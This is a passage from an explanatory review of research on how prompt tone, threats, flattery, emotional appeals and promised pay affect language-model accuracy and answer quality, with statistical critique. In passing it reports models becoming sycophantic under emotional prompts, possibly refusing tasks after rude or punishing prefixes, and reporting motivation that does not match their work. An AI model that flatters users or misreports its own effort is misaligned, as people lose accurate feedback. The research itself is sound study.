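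They also noted that the conflict with the earlier study was smaller than it looked. Their rudest wording was much milder than that of Yin and colleagues, whose rudest prompt called the model a scumbag. Without that prompt, the earlier scores for GPT-3.5 and Llama2-70B vary by only a few points within each model and do not steadily rise or fall with politeness.

In February 2026 Dobariya and Kumar gave GPT-4o the 50-question test again, and they published the results in the second version of *Mind Your Tone* that May. These are the average percentages of right answers over ten runs:

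| | Very polite | Polite | Neutral | Rude | Very rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 paper | 80.8 | 81.4 | 82.2 | 82.8 | 84.8 |
| February 2026 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 80.4 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

In the second test, accuracy no longer rose steadily as the wording got ruder. Very rude wording still scored highest, but only 0.4 points above very polite wording, and neutral wording fell from the middle to last. Very polite wording had done significantly worse than neutral in the first test (p = 0.002, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if tone had no effect), but it did significantly better in the second (p = 0.023).

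If both of those p-values are correct, something other than sampling must have differed between the two tests. OpenAI may have changed GPT-4o between them, and neither version of the paper gives a dated release that would let readers check. The settings may also have differed. In either case, a user who started insulting GPT-4o after the October headlines would have received almost no more correct answers by February than a user who was very polite.

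### Why ten runs of fifty questions prove so little

On a 50-question test, GPT-4o averaged about 40 right answers with very polite prompts and 42 with very rude ones, a difference of four percentage points.

An exact paired test can be used to assess a two-question difference. It ignores questions with the same result in both tones and counts only those that changed. If tone made no difference, each change would be like a coin toss, as likely to favour politeness as rudeness. The case most favourable to rudeness is that only two questions changed, both wrong with the polite prompt and right with the rude one. Two coin tosses match half the time, so p = 0.5, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Five changes in the same direction give p = 0.0625 and six give 0.031, so on 50 questions a difference must be at least six questions, or 12 points, to pass this test.

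Dobariya and Kumar got far smaller p-values because they compared runs instead of questions. Over ten runs, very rude prompts scored between 82% and 86%, and very polite prompts between 80% and 82%. A gap this consistent is unlikely to come from random variation between runs. But every run used the same 50 questions. If GPT-4o tends to get two of them right when the prompt is rude and wrong when it is polite, that difference will appear in most runs. More runs would measure the gap on these 50 questions more precisely, but would reveal very little about whether rudeness helps on other questions.

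With so few questions, errors in the answer key also matter. An AI wrote the key, and two errors would be enough to create the whole effect or hide one of the same size.

A convincing test needs many more questions. Let *q* be the share of questions whose result changes with tone, and *d* the net difference in accuracy that one hopes to find. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold, the required number of questions is roughly

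*n* = 7.84 × *q* / *d*²

where 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², the standard multiplier for that threshold and that power. Suppose tone changes the result on 10% of questions and the net gain is 2 points. Then *n* = 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.02², which is 1,960 questions. If tone changes 20% of results and the net gain is still 2 points, the number doubles, because more of the changes cancel each other and the gain is harder to see among them.

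The same formula also gives the smallest difference that a test of a given size would usually detect. With 50 questions and *q* at 10%, that difference is 12.5 points. Even if every change went the same way, tone would shift the score by only 10 points, so at this *q* a 50-question test can't reliably detect any effect of tone. With 570 questions the smallest detectable difference is 3.7 points, and with the 5,700 that Yin and colleagues used it is 1.2.

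### Threats and flattery on a longer exam

The 2026 version of *Mind Your Tone* added 570 MMLU questions, ten from each subject, to the earlier questions. It also added two extreme tones, flattering and threatening. The flattering prompts told the model that it was never wrong or that it was the greatest human invention. The threatening prompts included "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." Dobariya and Kumar tested four models, again with ten runs in each tone.

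OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, a small model, answered 82.4% of questions correctly with neutral prompts and 71.2% with threatening ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, also small, fell from 70.9% to 60.5% with flattering prompts and to 64.2% with threatening ones. GPT-4o lost only 2 percentage points with threatening prompts, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 1.3, from 89.4% to 90.7%.

The drops in accuracy for the two small models are far too large to be explained by the choice of questions. GPT-5-nano answered 63 fewer questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave effectively identical answers in all ten runs, so the researchers had to test across questions instead of runs, and its losses under flattery, threat and strong rudeness were all statistically significant. The gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash could reflect the questions chosen. It is only seven or eight questions, well below what a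 570-question test can usually detect if one in ten results changes, and its significance comes from comparing runs.

It is less clear whether the 63 lost answers were wrong letters or replies with no letter at all. The program looked for a letter in each reply, so a refusal, a complaint about the threat or an unfinished sentence would all count as errors. Dobariya and Kumar do not report how many replies had no readable letter. They suggest, in an explanation they call speculative, that GPT-5-nano may treat hostile wording as an attempt to get round its safeguards and divert effort from the problem to checking the request. If so, some of the lost answers could well be refusals, as with Llama2-70B, but the published scores are equally consistent with the model choosing more wrong letters.

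Length is another possible cause. The flattering openings were about 30 words long, while the neutral prompts had no opening. A small model that must answer immediately with a single letter may do worse after any 30 words of irrelevant text, whatever its tone. Separating the effect of tone from the effect of length would require a neutral opening of the same length.

#### The same models with room to reason

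Dobariya and Kumar dealt with the length problem in their follow-up, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, which again used ten questions from each MMLU subject. This time every tone, including neutral, had an opening of 18 to 25 words. They also instructed the models to reason step by step before they gave a letter. The table sets the two experiments side by side, in percentages of right answers:

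| | Neutral | Flattering | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, first experiment | 81.3 | 80.8 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 87.8 | 88.6 | 88.2 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5-nano, first experiment | 82.4 | 78.1 | 78.0 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5-nano, with reasoning | 86.4 | 86.3 | 87.0 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, first experiment | 89.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 90.1 | 89.2 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
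| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, first experiment | 70.9 | 60.5 | 67.0 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with reasoning | 88.2 | 86.8 | 86.0 | 87.0 |

In the later experiment, no model's best and worst scores across the seven tones differed by more than 3 points, compared with as much as 12.5 in the first. Threatening prompts had lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points in the first experiment, but that drop disappeared. The drop in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's score with flattering prompts shrank from 10 points to 1.4. With threatening prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash's earlier gain became a loss of 1.6 points, and GPT-4o's earlier loss became a small gain.

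Reasoning seems the most likely cause of the change, because a model that works through a problem can recover from a poor start. But the researchers also reworded the threats and asked for a fixed closing line containing the answer's letter, which should have made replies easier to read. If GPT-5-nano's accuracy fell earlier because its replies were unreadable, the closing line alone could have fixed the problem.

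Among the new openings, the rude one told the model not to "give any extra text" and to answer immediately, which contradicts the instruction to reason step by step. A lower score after this opening could come from the order to hurry rather than the rudeness, and a polite user who wrote "just the answer please, I'm in a rush" might see the same drop.

#### When the wrong answer is the better one

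The widest gap in the follow-up was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which scored 88.2% after the neutral opening and 85.3% after the rude one. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* reports that the model got 25 questions right after the neutral opening but wrong after the rude one. The net difference was 17 questions, so it must have got eight right only after the rude opening. An exact paired test on a 25 to 8 split gives p = 0.005, which is good evidence of a real difference, even though chance may have helped make this gap the widest.

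The researchers printed the model's reasoning for three of the 25. In one, about the shape of a thionyl chloride molecule, the model miscounted electrons after the rude opening and gave a wrong answer. After the neutral opening, it made the same mistake but corrected it halfway through a longer reply.

Another question contained only the words "Cultural homogenization" and four options such as "1,3,4", with the numbered statements missing. After the rude opening, the model replied that the answer could not be determined. After the neutral opening, it invented plausible statements, guessed, and chose the correct letter. The program marked the first reply wrong and the second right, though a user who had left out half of a question would presumably prefer the first. This also confirms that at least one of the 25 "errors" was a reply with no letter.

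The last of the three questions is about the angle at which a cannon on a moving truck should be pointed so that the ball goes as far as possible. The truck moves forward at 5 metres per second, the ball leaves the barrel at 50, and the options are 5°, 41°, 45° and 49°. After the rude opening the model chose 45°, but the key gives 49°. For a launch from ground level, the distance is proportional to (5 + 50 cos *θ*) × 50 sin *θ*, which is 1,426.8 at 45° and 1,426.5 at 49°. The key is therefore wrong, because the ball goes about five centimetres farther at 45°. The true optimum, about 47°, is not among the options. After the rude opening, the model reached the best available answer by bad reasoning, dismissing the truck's speed as irrelevant. After the neutral opening, it reasoned much better but then made an arithmetic error that happened to give the key's answer.

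Three examples are too few to show how common such cases are among the 25. But the largest difference anyone found on the test was 17 questions, so a handful of faulty questions could matter a good deal.

### Large swings that cancel out

The same two researchers have tested GPT-4o four times, with a different pattern each time. In the October paper, very rude prompts scored highest and very polite ones lowest, a gap of 4.0 points. In February, very rude prompts scored highest and neutral ones lowest, a gap of 2.2 points. On the 570 questions, neutral prompts scored highest and threatening ones lowest, a gap of 2.0 points. With reasoning, rude prompts scored highest and neutral ones lowest, a gap of 1.2 points. If any tone had a stable effect on GPT-4o's accuracy, it should have ranked in the same place more than once on the larger tests.

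Results on individual questions help to explain the instability. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) used 198 very hard biology, physics and chemistry questions from the GPQA Diamond set. They asked each question 100 times beginning with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times beginning with "I order you to answer the following question". On one question, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 61 percentage points between the two openings. On another, it differed by 63 points in the opposite direction. Gaps that large are very unlikely to be due to chance with 100 attempts for each opening.

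But over the whole test, the two openings led to about the same number of right answers. The researchers list the ten largest differences in each direction for GPT-4o. These add up to 3.2 questions in one direction and 4.0 in the other, a net difference of less than one question out of 198.

Meincke and colleagues also counted how many questions the models got right on every attempt, on at least 90 attempts, and on at least 51. Only one of the six comparisons between polite and commanding prompts was significant. With "please", the share of questions that GPT-4o mini, the smaller model, got right on at least 51 attempts was 6.6 points higher. Removing an instruction about how to format the answer made a bigger difference. It lowered the share of questions answered correctly on every attempt by 8.6 points for GPT-4o and 12.1 points for GPT-4o mini.

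This probably happens because some questions leave a model almost evenly split between two options, so any change in the prompt, even one unrelated to tone, can change its answer. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* cites work by Melanie Sclar and colleagues in which small changes of format and wording moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points on some tests. To attribute a difference to tone, a study should therefore test many wordings of each tone and check that accuracy varies more between tones than between wordings of the same tone. The follow-up by Dobariya and Kumar used one opening for each tone, and Meincke and colleagues tested one "please" and one "I order you". Their results are therefore evidence about those particular wordings at least as much as about politeness or rudeness in general.

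The same pattern appears with Gemini 2.5 Flash in the 2026 version of *Mind Your Tone*. The model's overall score varied by 1.3 points across tones, but in the most sensitive subjects, which included professional law and formal logic, the best and worst tones were 18 to 23 points apart. Each subject had only ten questions, so these gaps amount to about two questions, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

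These swings could easily mislead a careful user. Suppose someone tests a chatbot with one hard question, asking it twenty times politely and twenty times as an order, and finds that the order works far better. The difference may be real and may return the next day, but it wouldn't show that orders work better in general, because "please" is as likely to work better on the next question. There is no known way to tell beforehand which form will work better on a given question.

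### What remains when the test is large enough

In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) closely repeated the October study with enough questions, using 1,446 exam questions in six subjects. They borrowed one very polite and one very rude opening from that study, along with its instruction to give only a letter. They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. They ran every question ten times in each tone, averaged the runs, and then tested across questions, the comparison needed to generalize to other questions.

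Of 54 comparisons within single subjects, four were statistically significant, all in philosophy or law. Chance alone would produce two or three if tone had no effect. In three of the four, accuracy was 1.9 to 3.2 points lower with very rude wording than with neutral wording. In the fourth, it was 2.1 points lower with very polite wording.

The smaller differences point the same way. Very rude wording did worse than the alternative in 27 of 36 comparisons and better in only five, though the comparisons are not independent, because each set of very rude answers appears in two of them. When Cai and colleagues pooled the subjects, most differences were again too small to distinguish from zero. The clearest exception was Llama 4 Scout on 1,015 humanities questions, where very rude wording lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points compared with neutral (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.1), or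 about 20 questions. This difference would remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of pooled comparisons.

The advantage of rudeness did not reappear in a test with the same insults and nearly thirty times as many questions, and one of the three models did slightly worse with rude prompts. The best available estimate seems to be that mild insults lower accuracy by 0 to 2 points, depending on the model, when it must answer at once. Stronger abuse, threats and heavy flattery can lower a small or old model's accuracy much more.

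For most people, the relevant choice is between a plain request and a polite one. The blunt messages that dominated the Claude conversations studied by Shao and colleagues were terse commands or bare requests, close to the plain question that several of these studies call neutral. In the 570-question test in *Mind Your Tone*, the two polite tones changed scores by about 2 points at most compared with the plain question. Both Gemini models gained and both OpenAI models lost, but 570 questions are too few to establish differences that small.

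### Newer models and emotional wording

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that were old or small by 2026. OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in July 2024, and Meincke and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. In most of the tests, researchers also asked for an answer without an explanation, but people don't usually use a chatbot that way for difficult work.

*TEMPER* (2026) tested eighteen reasoning models, from very small ones to the frontier models of the time. The researchers trained a model to rewrite mathematics problems in emotional language while keeping every number and relationship. Accuracy fell by 2 to 10 points. By their own measure, the rewriting preserved the content in 98% to 100% of cases, so lost information might explain a fall of about 2 points but hardly one of 10. Some kinds of emotional wording evidently make reasoning models less accurate.

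An insult at the start of a prompt leaves the question unchanged, and a model can in principle ignore it. In the rewritten problems, however, the emotional language is mixed in with the numbers, so the model has to pick out the mathematics. An angry, rushed account of a billing error is closer to those problems than a clear question with "you idiot" added.

Luo and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in experiments with spoken questions. Eight models were as accurate when the speaker sounded frustrated as when the speaker sounded neutral, on tests that included GPQA and a harder version of MMLU. Seven of the eight recognised strong acted anger in at least 73% of recordings but did not report the milder frustration used in the test, so they may not have detected it. The researchers conclude that the models are truly robust only to frustrated wording, which they do detect, and that the steady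 scores are little evidence of how accurate the models would be if they recognised a voice as angry.

No published multiple-choice test of tone appears to cover the flagship models released in 2026. Such a test would need many hard questions. GPT-5-nano scored above 99% in all five tones on the 50 questions from the October study, and Dobariya and Kumar wrote that more advanced models seemed unaffected by tone. But the same model's score fell 11 points on the harder set of 570 questions when the prompts were threatening.

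## Do encouragement, emotional appeals or promises of money improve the work?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, reported large gains from adding a short emotional phrase to the end of an ordinary prompt, a method they called EmotionPrompt. Much of the advice to motivate models goes back to this paper.

### How EmotionPrompt got its headline figures

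Li and colleagues wrote eleven phrases based on psychological theories of motivation. Some stressed the stakes ("This is very important to my career"), some asked for care ("You'd better be sure"), and some encouraged the model ("Believe in your abilities and strive for excellence"). They tested the phrases on six models, from the small Flan-T5-Large to GPT-4, using 24 fairly simple tasks from the Instruction Induction collection and 21 harder ones from BIG-Bench. They reported relative improvements of 8% on Instruction Induction and 115% on BIG-Bench.

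Both figures come from the best of the eleven phrases. These are some of the average scores for the six models:

| | No phrase | Average of the eleven phrases | Best of the eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, no worked examples | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| Instruction Induction, five worked examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| BIG-Bench, prompts written by experts | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
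| BIG-Bench, prompts written by a program | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

On the BIG-Bench scale, 0 is random guessing and 100 is human expert performance. The best phrase raised the score by 17% for the experts' prompts and by 213% for the program's prompts, which gives the famous average of 115%. Most of that average comes from the 213% increase, which was a rise of five points from a score barely above guessing.

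Choosing the best phrase after seeing the scores also inflates the gain. If the eleven phrases had no effect and their scores varied only by chance, the highest would still tend to beat the ordinary prompt by about 1.6 standard deviations. A user who picks a phrase without knowing the right answers should expect a gain closer to the one in the middle column, which is less than half a point with the experts' prompts and no worked examples. GPT-4, the strongest of the six models, scored lower on average on Instruction Induction with the phrases than without them (78.96 against 80.75). The second row is better evidence for EmotionPrompt, because all six models gained on average and GPT-4 rose from 82.13 to 84.12.

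Some of the phrases also changed the task. One asked the model for a confidence score, and the phrase that did best on BIG-Bench also asked it to explain the main reasons for its answer. Any gain from such a phrase could come from the extra instruction.

Li and colleagues also tested three models on 817 questions designed to draw out false answers, and measured how many replies were true and how many were informative. When the prompt included "You'd better be sure", the share of true replies from one model, Vicuna, rose from 77% to 99%, but the share of informative ones fell from 32% to 0%. The rise in true replies probably reflects noncommittal answers, which are rarely false.

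Finally, 106 people rated pairs of GPT-4 replies to 30 questions, with one reply to the ordinary prompt and one to the emotional prompt. Replies to the emotional prompts scored 10.9% higher on average for performance, truthfulness and responsibility. The raters could notice improvements that an answer key would miss. But GPT-4 wrote only one pair per question, so all the raters judged the same 30 pairs, and a second set of replies might have given a different result.

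### More reported motivation, but no better work

Offers of money became popular a little later. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested tips of $1 to $1,000 because a social media post had suggested that tipping gets better responses. The most detailed study of such promises, *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026), also asked the models how motivated they were.

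The researchers collected 1,305 tasks, including programming, story writing, summaries and logic puzzles, along with some that a chatbot can't or shouldn't do. They gave the tasks to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each task appeared once with no prefix and once with each of ten prefixes. Eight prefixes were meant to motivate, including one that promised "a $1000 reward" for success. The other two were meant to discourage, by calling the task meaningless or effort futile.

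In one session a model rated its motivation for the task from 1 to 100. In a separate session it did the task, and GPT-4o then scored the reply from 1 to 7 on seven qualities, such as accuracy, completeness and creativity. The average of the seven is the performance score. GPT-4o was thus an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores the output of another model. It apparently saw the task and the reply without the prefix, so it was blinded unless the reply gave the prefix away. These are the averages for the five models:

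| Prefix | Reported motivation | Judged performance | Reply length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 5.41 | 541 |
| Competition | 84.2 | 5.39 | 534 |
| Purpose | 85.1 | 5.34 | 549 |
| Encouragement | 83.9 | 5.34 | 521 |
| Guilt | 82.3 | 5.33 | 524 |
| Promise of money | 82.4 | 5.22 | 523 |
| Loss of money | 91.3 | 5.18 | 569 |
| Legacy | 79.2 | 5.15 | 412 |
| Punishment | 87.4 | 4.87 | 411 |
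| Futility | 68.1 | 5.16 | 465 |
| Meaninglessness | 55.5 | 5.00 | 381 |

With every motivating prefix, the models reported more motivation on average than with no prefix, but the judge scored their work lower. Promising Mistral 7B $1,000, for example, raised its reported motivation from 81.0 to 85.0 but lowered its judged performance from 5.105 to 5.010 on a seven-point scale. That drop is statistically significant (p = 0.001) but too small for most users to notice.

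In forty comparisons, covering eight motivating prefixes on each of five models, reported motivation rose significantly in 36. Performance rose significantly in only one, when Gemini 2.0 Flash received the competition prefix (5.46 to 5.53), and fell significantly in 28. Nahum and colleagues warn against relying on averages across models. For example, the punishment prefix lowered Llama's score from 5.28 to 3.75, while no other model lost more than half a point. Llama's replies also shrank from 527 tokens to 303, so it may have refused some tasks, as an older Llama model did with rude exam questions.

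The discouraging prefixes had a more consistent effect. Both lowered performance and effort scores in all five models. This could happen without anything like low morale in the model. The futility prefix includes the statement that "there is no point in trying hard", and a model trained to follow instructions may take that as a request for less work and comply. A promise of money gives the model no information about how to do the task better.

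A model's reported motivation can fail to match the quality of its work. With the futility prefix, GPT-4o reported more motivation than usual (85.8 against 81.6) but scored lower on the work itself (5.52 against 5.77). Mistral's choices didn't match its performance either. Given two tasks, one with a promise of money, it chose the paid one 95% of the time, but the same promise did not improve its output.

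Nahum and colleagues put more weight on another result, a correlation across tasks of .33 to .41 between reported motivation and judged performance, depending on when and how they asked about motivation. This is probably because models reported little motivation for tasks they do badly, such as counting to a billion. The type of task alone accounted for 68% of the variation in motivation reported before the task. A low rating may therefore be a useful warning that a task suits the model badly. But a prefix that raises the rating doesn't make the task easier, and a model's statement that it is motivated is not evidence that its output will be better.

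#### What the judge may have missed

The small losses in performance are less certain than the lack of gains. GPT-4o judged its own replies along with those of the other models, and an LLM judge can favor replies that a human reader wouldn't. Replies also had a 1,000-token limit. With the promise of money, Gemini's average reply grew from 761 tokens to 830, and its effort score rose while its overall score fell. The limit may have cut off the ends of some of the longer replies.

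Effort and quality scores also diverged for GPT-4o. The judge scored its replies after encouragement higher for effort (5.97 against 5.83) but lower overall (5.69 against 5.77). A user who takes visible effort as a sign of quality could well conclude that the encouragement had worked.

### Offering newer models fifty cents an answer

Tasks with exact answers avoid the problem of relying on a judge. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) used eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as adding numbers, counting the zeros in a table and solving small sudokus. They tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which were much newer than those in the motivation study.

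The experiment crossed two changes to the prompt. One version offered a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer, and another stated that there was no pay. Half of the prompts also told the model that it was a human participant in an academic experiment. A control prompt mentioned neither. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | No pay | $0.50 per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No human role | 68.1 | 68.6 |
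| Told to be a human participant | 68.6 | 68.6 |

The control scored 68.5%. Each model tried each task 20 times in every condition, for a total of 3,680 attempts per condition. An effect of more than about three points on these tasks is therefore unlikely. The models had little room to improve on four of the tasks, which were very easy, but they had more room on sudoku, where average accuracy was only 25%, and on counting zeros, where it was 27%. Opposite effects in different models could have cancelled out in the average, so Belotti and colleagues compared every model on every task. They found small differences in both directions, most of them no more than two answers out of 20, and no pattern that held across the two versions of the experiment.

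They explain the result by saying that a model can't adjust its effort, because its design fixes the computation for each query. That seems too strong, since Nahum and colleagues found that prefixes changed the length of replies a good deal, and a longer reply takes more computation. Belotti and colleagues also set the models' reasoning effort to "high" wherever they could, so an offer of pay may have had less room to increase it. A safer conclusion is that promises of pay can change how much a model writes without making its answers more accurate.

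What the promise rewards may matter more. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B arithmetic and calendar problems, promising praise for caution in one version and for confident, concise answers in the other. When promised praise for caution, the model hedged more and its hidden reasoning was about 550 characters longer. At the medium reasoning setting, it scored 62.5% with both versions. At the high setting, it got 19 of 24 answers right with the cautious version and 16 with the confident one, a difference that could easily be chance.

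Pressure to be accurate can even make a recent model guess when it lacks evidence. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), researchers asked models to label the people described in short texts, for example by occupation. Some texts lacked the necessary evidence, so the correct label was "cannot determine". Adding one sentence that demanded accuracy and threatened the model with evaluation made GPT-5.6 Luna more likely to guess instead of choosing that label. But when a text contained evidence that conflicted with the guess, errors of this kind stayed at or below 0.1% whatever the wording. The added sentence seems to have mattered mainly when the text didn't contain enough evidence for an answer.

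### Users who sound happy, angry or insecure

People also express emotion without trying to motivate the model. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, 2026) put a short sentence such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" before test questions. The sentences expressed happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise, and the questions came from six test collections, ranging from school mathematics and medical exams to social situations. The main experiment used the open models Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2.

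Most of the changes were small. On the school mathematics problems, none of the six emotions changed the accuracy of any of the three models by more than half a percentage point from baselines of 94% to 95%. A fourth model, GPT-OSS, scored 1.8 points lower after an angry opening. Accuracy varied more on the social questions, but the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. Stronger wording made little difference on the medical questions, even when "I am angry" became "I am extremely angry". Sentences written by people had about the same effect as those written by GPT-4o.

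Zhao and colleagues then tried matching the emotion to each question. They ran the training questions with all six emotional openings, recorded which ones led to right answers, and trained a small network to predict the best opening from the question's content. For each new question, the network picked one emotion and the model answered once. The gains were modest but more consistent than those from a fixed emotion, and the researchers conclude that emotional wording has a weak effect that depends on the question.

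The emotion itself may not be responsible for the result. Polite and commanding openings also produced large, opposite swings on individual questions, and a network might learn to choose among six neutral openings just as well. The researchers compared their method with no emotion and with the average of the six fixed emotions, which doesn't rule this out. An ordinary user can't apply the finding, because learning which emotion suits which question takes a large set of similar questions with known answers.

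#### Accuracy and flattery

Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, tested whether emotional wording makes a model more agreeable as well as more accurate. They added expressions of joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity, with intensities from 1 to 10, to prompts for GPT-4o mini. People wrote 17 of these expressions, and GPT-4o mini generated another 415 from them.

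Accuracy on factual questions improved most with positive emotion. It rose from 91% to 93% when people wrote the encouragement, the largest gain in the study, and stayed at 92% when people wrote expressions of anger. The researchers ran no significance tests, and accuracy for prompts without any emotional addition ranged from 89% to 93% between comparisons, a four-point spread that is twice the largest gain.

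To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked the model for feedback on arguments, mathematical solutions and poems, with and without the emotional addition to the prompt. GPT-4o mini picked the more positive of the two replies. A score of 0.5 means no difference, and a higher score means that the emotional prompt drew the more positive feedback more often. Encouragement written by the model scored 0.62 for arguments, 0.73 for mathematics and 0.61 for poems. They conclude that positive emotion increases both accuracy and sycophancy.

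The two increases came from different prompts, however. Encouragement written by people produced the larger gain in accuracy, but its positivity scores were 0.53, 0.48 and 0.39, so feedback on mathematics and poems became slightly less positive. More positive feedback is also not necessarily sycophantic, since a model may answer a cheerful message cheerfully and still point out every mistake. Feedback on insecure prompts written by the model scored only 0.22 to 0.27, and some of this harsher feedback could be sycophantic if the model was agreeing with users who doubted their own work. Since GPT-4o mini wrote most of the prompts, answered them and judged the answers, the study provides little evidence about other models.

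### Why the studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when the results are compared in the same way. Li and colleagues based their headline results on the best of eleven phrases, while Zhao and colleagues looked at each emotion separately. On average, the EmotionPrompt phrases added 0.33 and 0.45 points to ordinary prompts without examples, close to the small shifts that Zhao and colleagues found three years later in quite different models.

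It also matters where the emotion appears. The other studies added a phrase or a sentence to the question, whereas the larger losses in *TEMPER* came from emotional language inside the problem itself. Joy did the least harm, lowering scores by 1.9 points on average, while disgust lowered them by 6.4. In one example, a man drives west for 5 hours and then east for 8 hours at 18 miles per hour, and the question is how far he ends up from home. A small model correctly answered 54 miles when the wording was neutral. When the problem described "revolting" hours and "nauseating" trips, the model answered 234, the total distance driven. The strongest models tested, GPT-5.4 and o3, lost only 1 to 3 points.

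Zhao and colleagues also rewrote the mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by as much as 8 points. They attribute the drop to the paraphrasing. But in *TEMPER*, careful paraphrases without emotion caused no consistent loss. Surprise was also among the least harmful emotions in *TEMPER*, whereas it was the most harmful for every model in Zhao and colleagues' rewritten problems. Some of their rewrites may therefore have damaged the problems themselves.

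The losses in *TEMPER* were partly reversible. When a trained model rewrote the emotional problems in neutral language, without seeing the originals, the tested models solved 70% of the problems they had got wrong because of the emotional wording. Telling the models to ignore emotional language worked less well. It helped two of the eight models and made the loss worse in five.

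## Does tone change longer written answers?

Multiple-choice tests score only the letter chosen, but people mostly ask chatbots for explanations, drafts and advice. In those replies, the tone of a request could affect length, coverage, readability and accuracy, and one can increase while another decreases. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at several lengths and used a program to check each statement against Wikipedia and Google. The program found support for 94.5% of the statements in 100-word biographies and 90.5% in those of about 500 words, so the longer biographies gave readers more true information but also more false information. The model seems to give its most reliable information first and then add less reliable details.

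Programs can score thousands of long answers, but it is hard to find a score that reliably measures quality. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, had experts in seven fields choose between pairs of answers and found that no existing automatic measure predicted their choices. They recommended scoring qualities such as factuality and completeness separately instead of relying on one overall number. LLM judges have since done better. In Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, GPT-4's detailed scores for open-ended answers correlated with human ratings at 0.55 to 0.84, depending on which model had written the answers. A popular measure that compares an answer's meaning with that of a reference answer correlated at only −0.10 to 0.26. Specialists' judgments are harder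 to match, and on long research reports, computed overall scores agreed with the preferences of the most expert readers only 57.3% of the time, according to *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026).

### Eight scores, none for accuracy

Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, tested how tone affects written explanations. Their PLUM collection has 100 requests in each of five tones in English, Hindi and Spanish. They sent all 1,500 to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini Pro, DeepSeek-Chat and Llama 3, once with no earlier conversation, once after polite turns and once after impolite ones, which produced 22,500 pairs of prompts and replies.

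Software gave each reply eight scores, nearly all between 0 and 1, and averaged them into one quality score. The last column below gives a way to raise each score without improving the answer.

| Score | What the software measures | What could also raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Similarity in meaning between each sentence and the next | Repetition |
| Clarity | Share of sentences that a classifier accepts as grammatical | Fluent nonsense |
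| Depth | How widely the words scatter within groups of related words | Rambling |
| Responsiveness | How far the reply seems to agree with the prompt rather than contradict it | Restating the question |
| Context retention | Similarity between the reply and the earlier questions | Returning to an old subject |
| Lack of toxicity | Absence of offensive language | A courteous refusal |
| Conciseness | Number of distinct ideas relative to length | Leaving things out |
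| Readability | Short words and short sentences | Avoiding a necessary technical term |

None of the eight PLUM scores measures factual accuracy. In one experiment, Zhao, Liu and colleagues changed an actor's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. A change like that would introduce an error into a biography but barely change its PLUM scores.

Some of the scores may also be biased by tone. One of the rude prompts is "You probably do not even understand quantum entanglement, but explain it anyway." A good explanation contradicts the claim that the model doesn't understand, so it could lose points for responsiveness. The context retention scores are also hard to interpret, because replies with no earlier conversation still scored about 0.5 in English, and the paper does not explain what the software compared them with.

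### Where the 11% comes from

The paper's summary states that polite prompts improve average response quality by "upto 11%" and that impolite tones worsen it. These are the English scores, averaged over the three kinds of history:

| Tone of the request | Example | Five models | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | "Could you please help me understand…" | 0.595 | 0.585 |
| Deferential | "I am sorry to bother you, but…" | 0.598 | 0.583 |
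| Challenging | "Seriously? You don't already know…" | 0.599 | 0.652 |
| Condescending | "You probably do not even understand…" | 0.609 | 0.613 |
| Plain command | "Explain quantum entanglement." | 0.628 | 0.618 |

The two polite tones ranked last, but the differences were small, and Mehta and colleagues found no significant effect of the request's tone in English (p = 0.21). Llama 3 scored 11% higher with challenging requests than with friendly ones, so the same results could be cited selectively to argue for rudeness.

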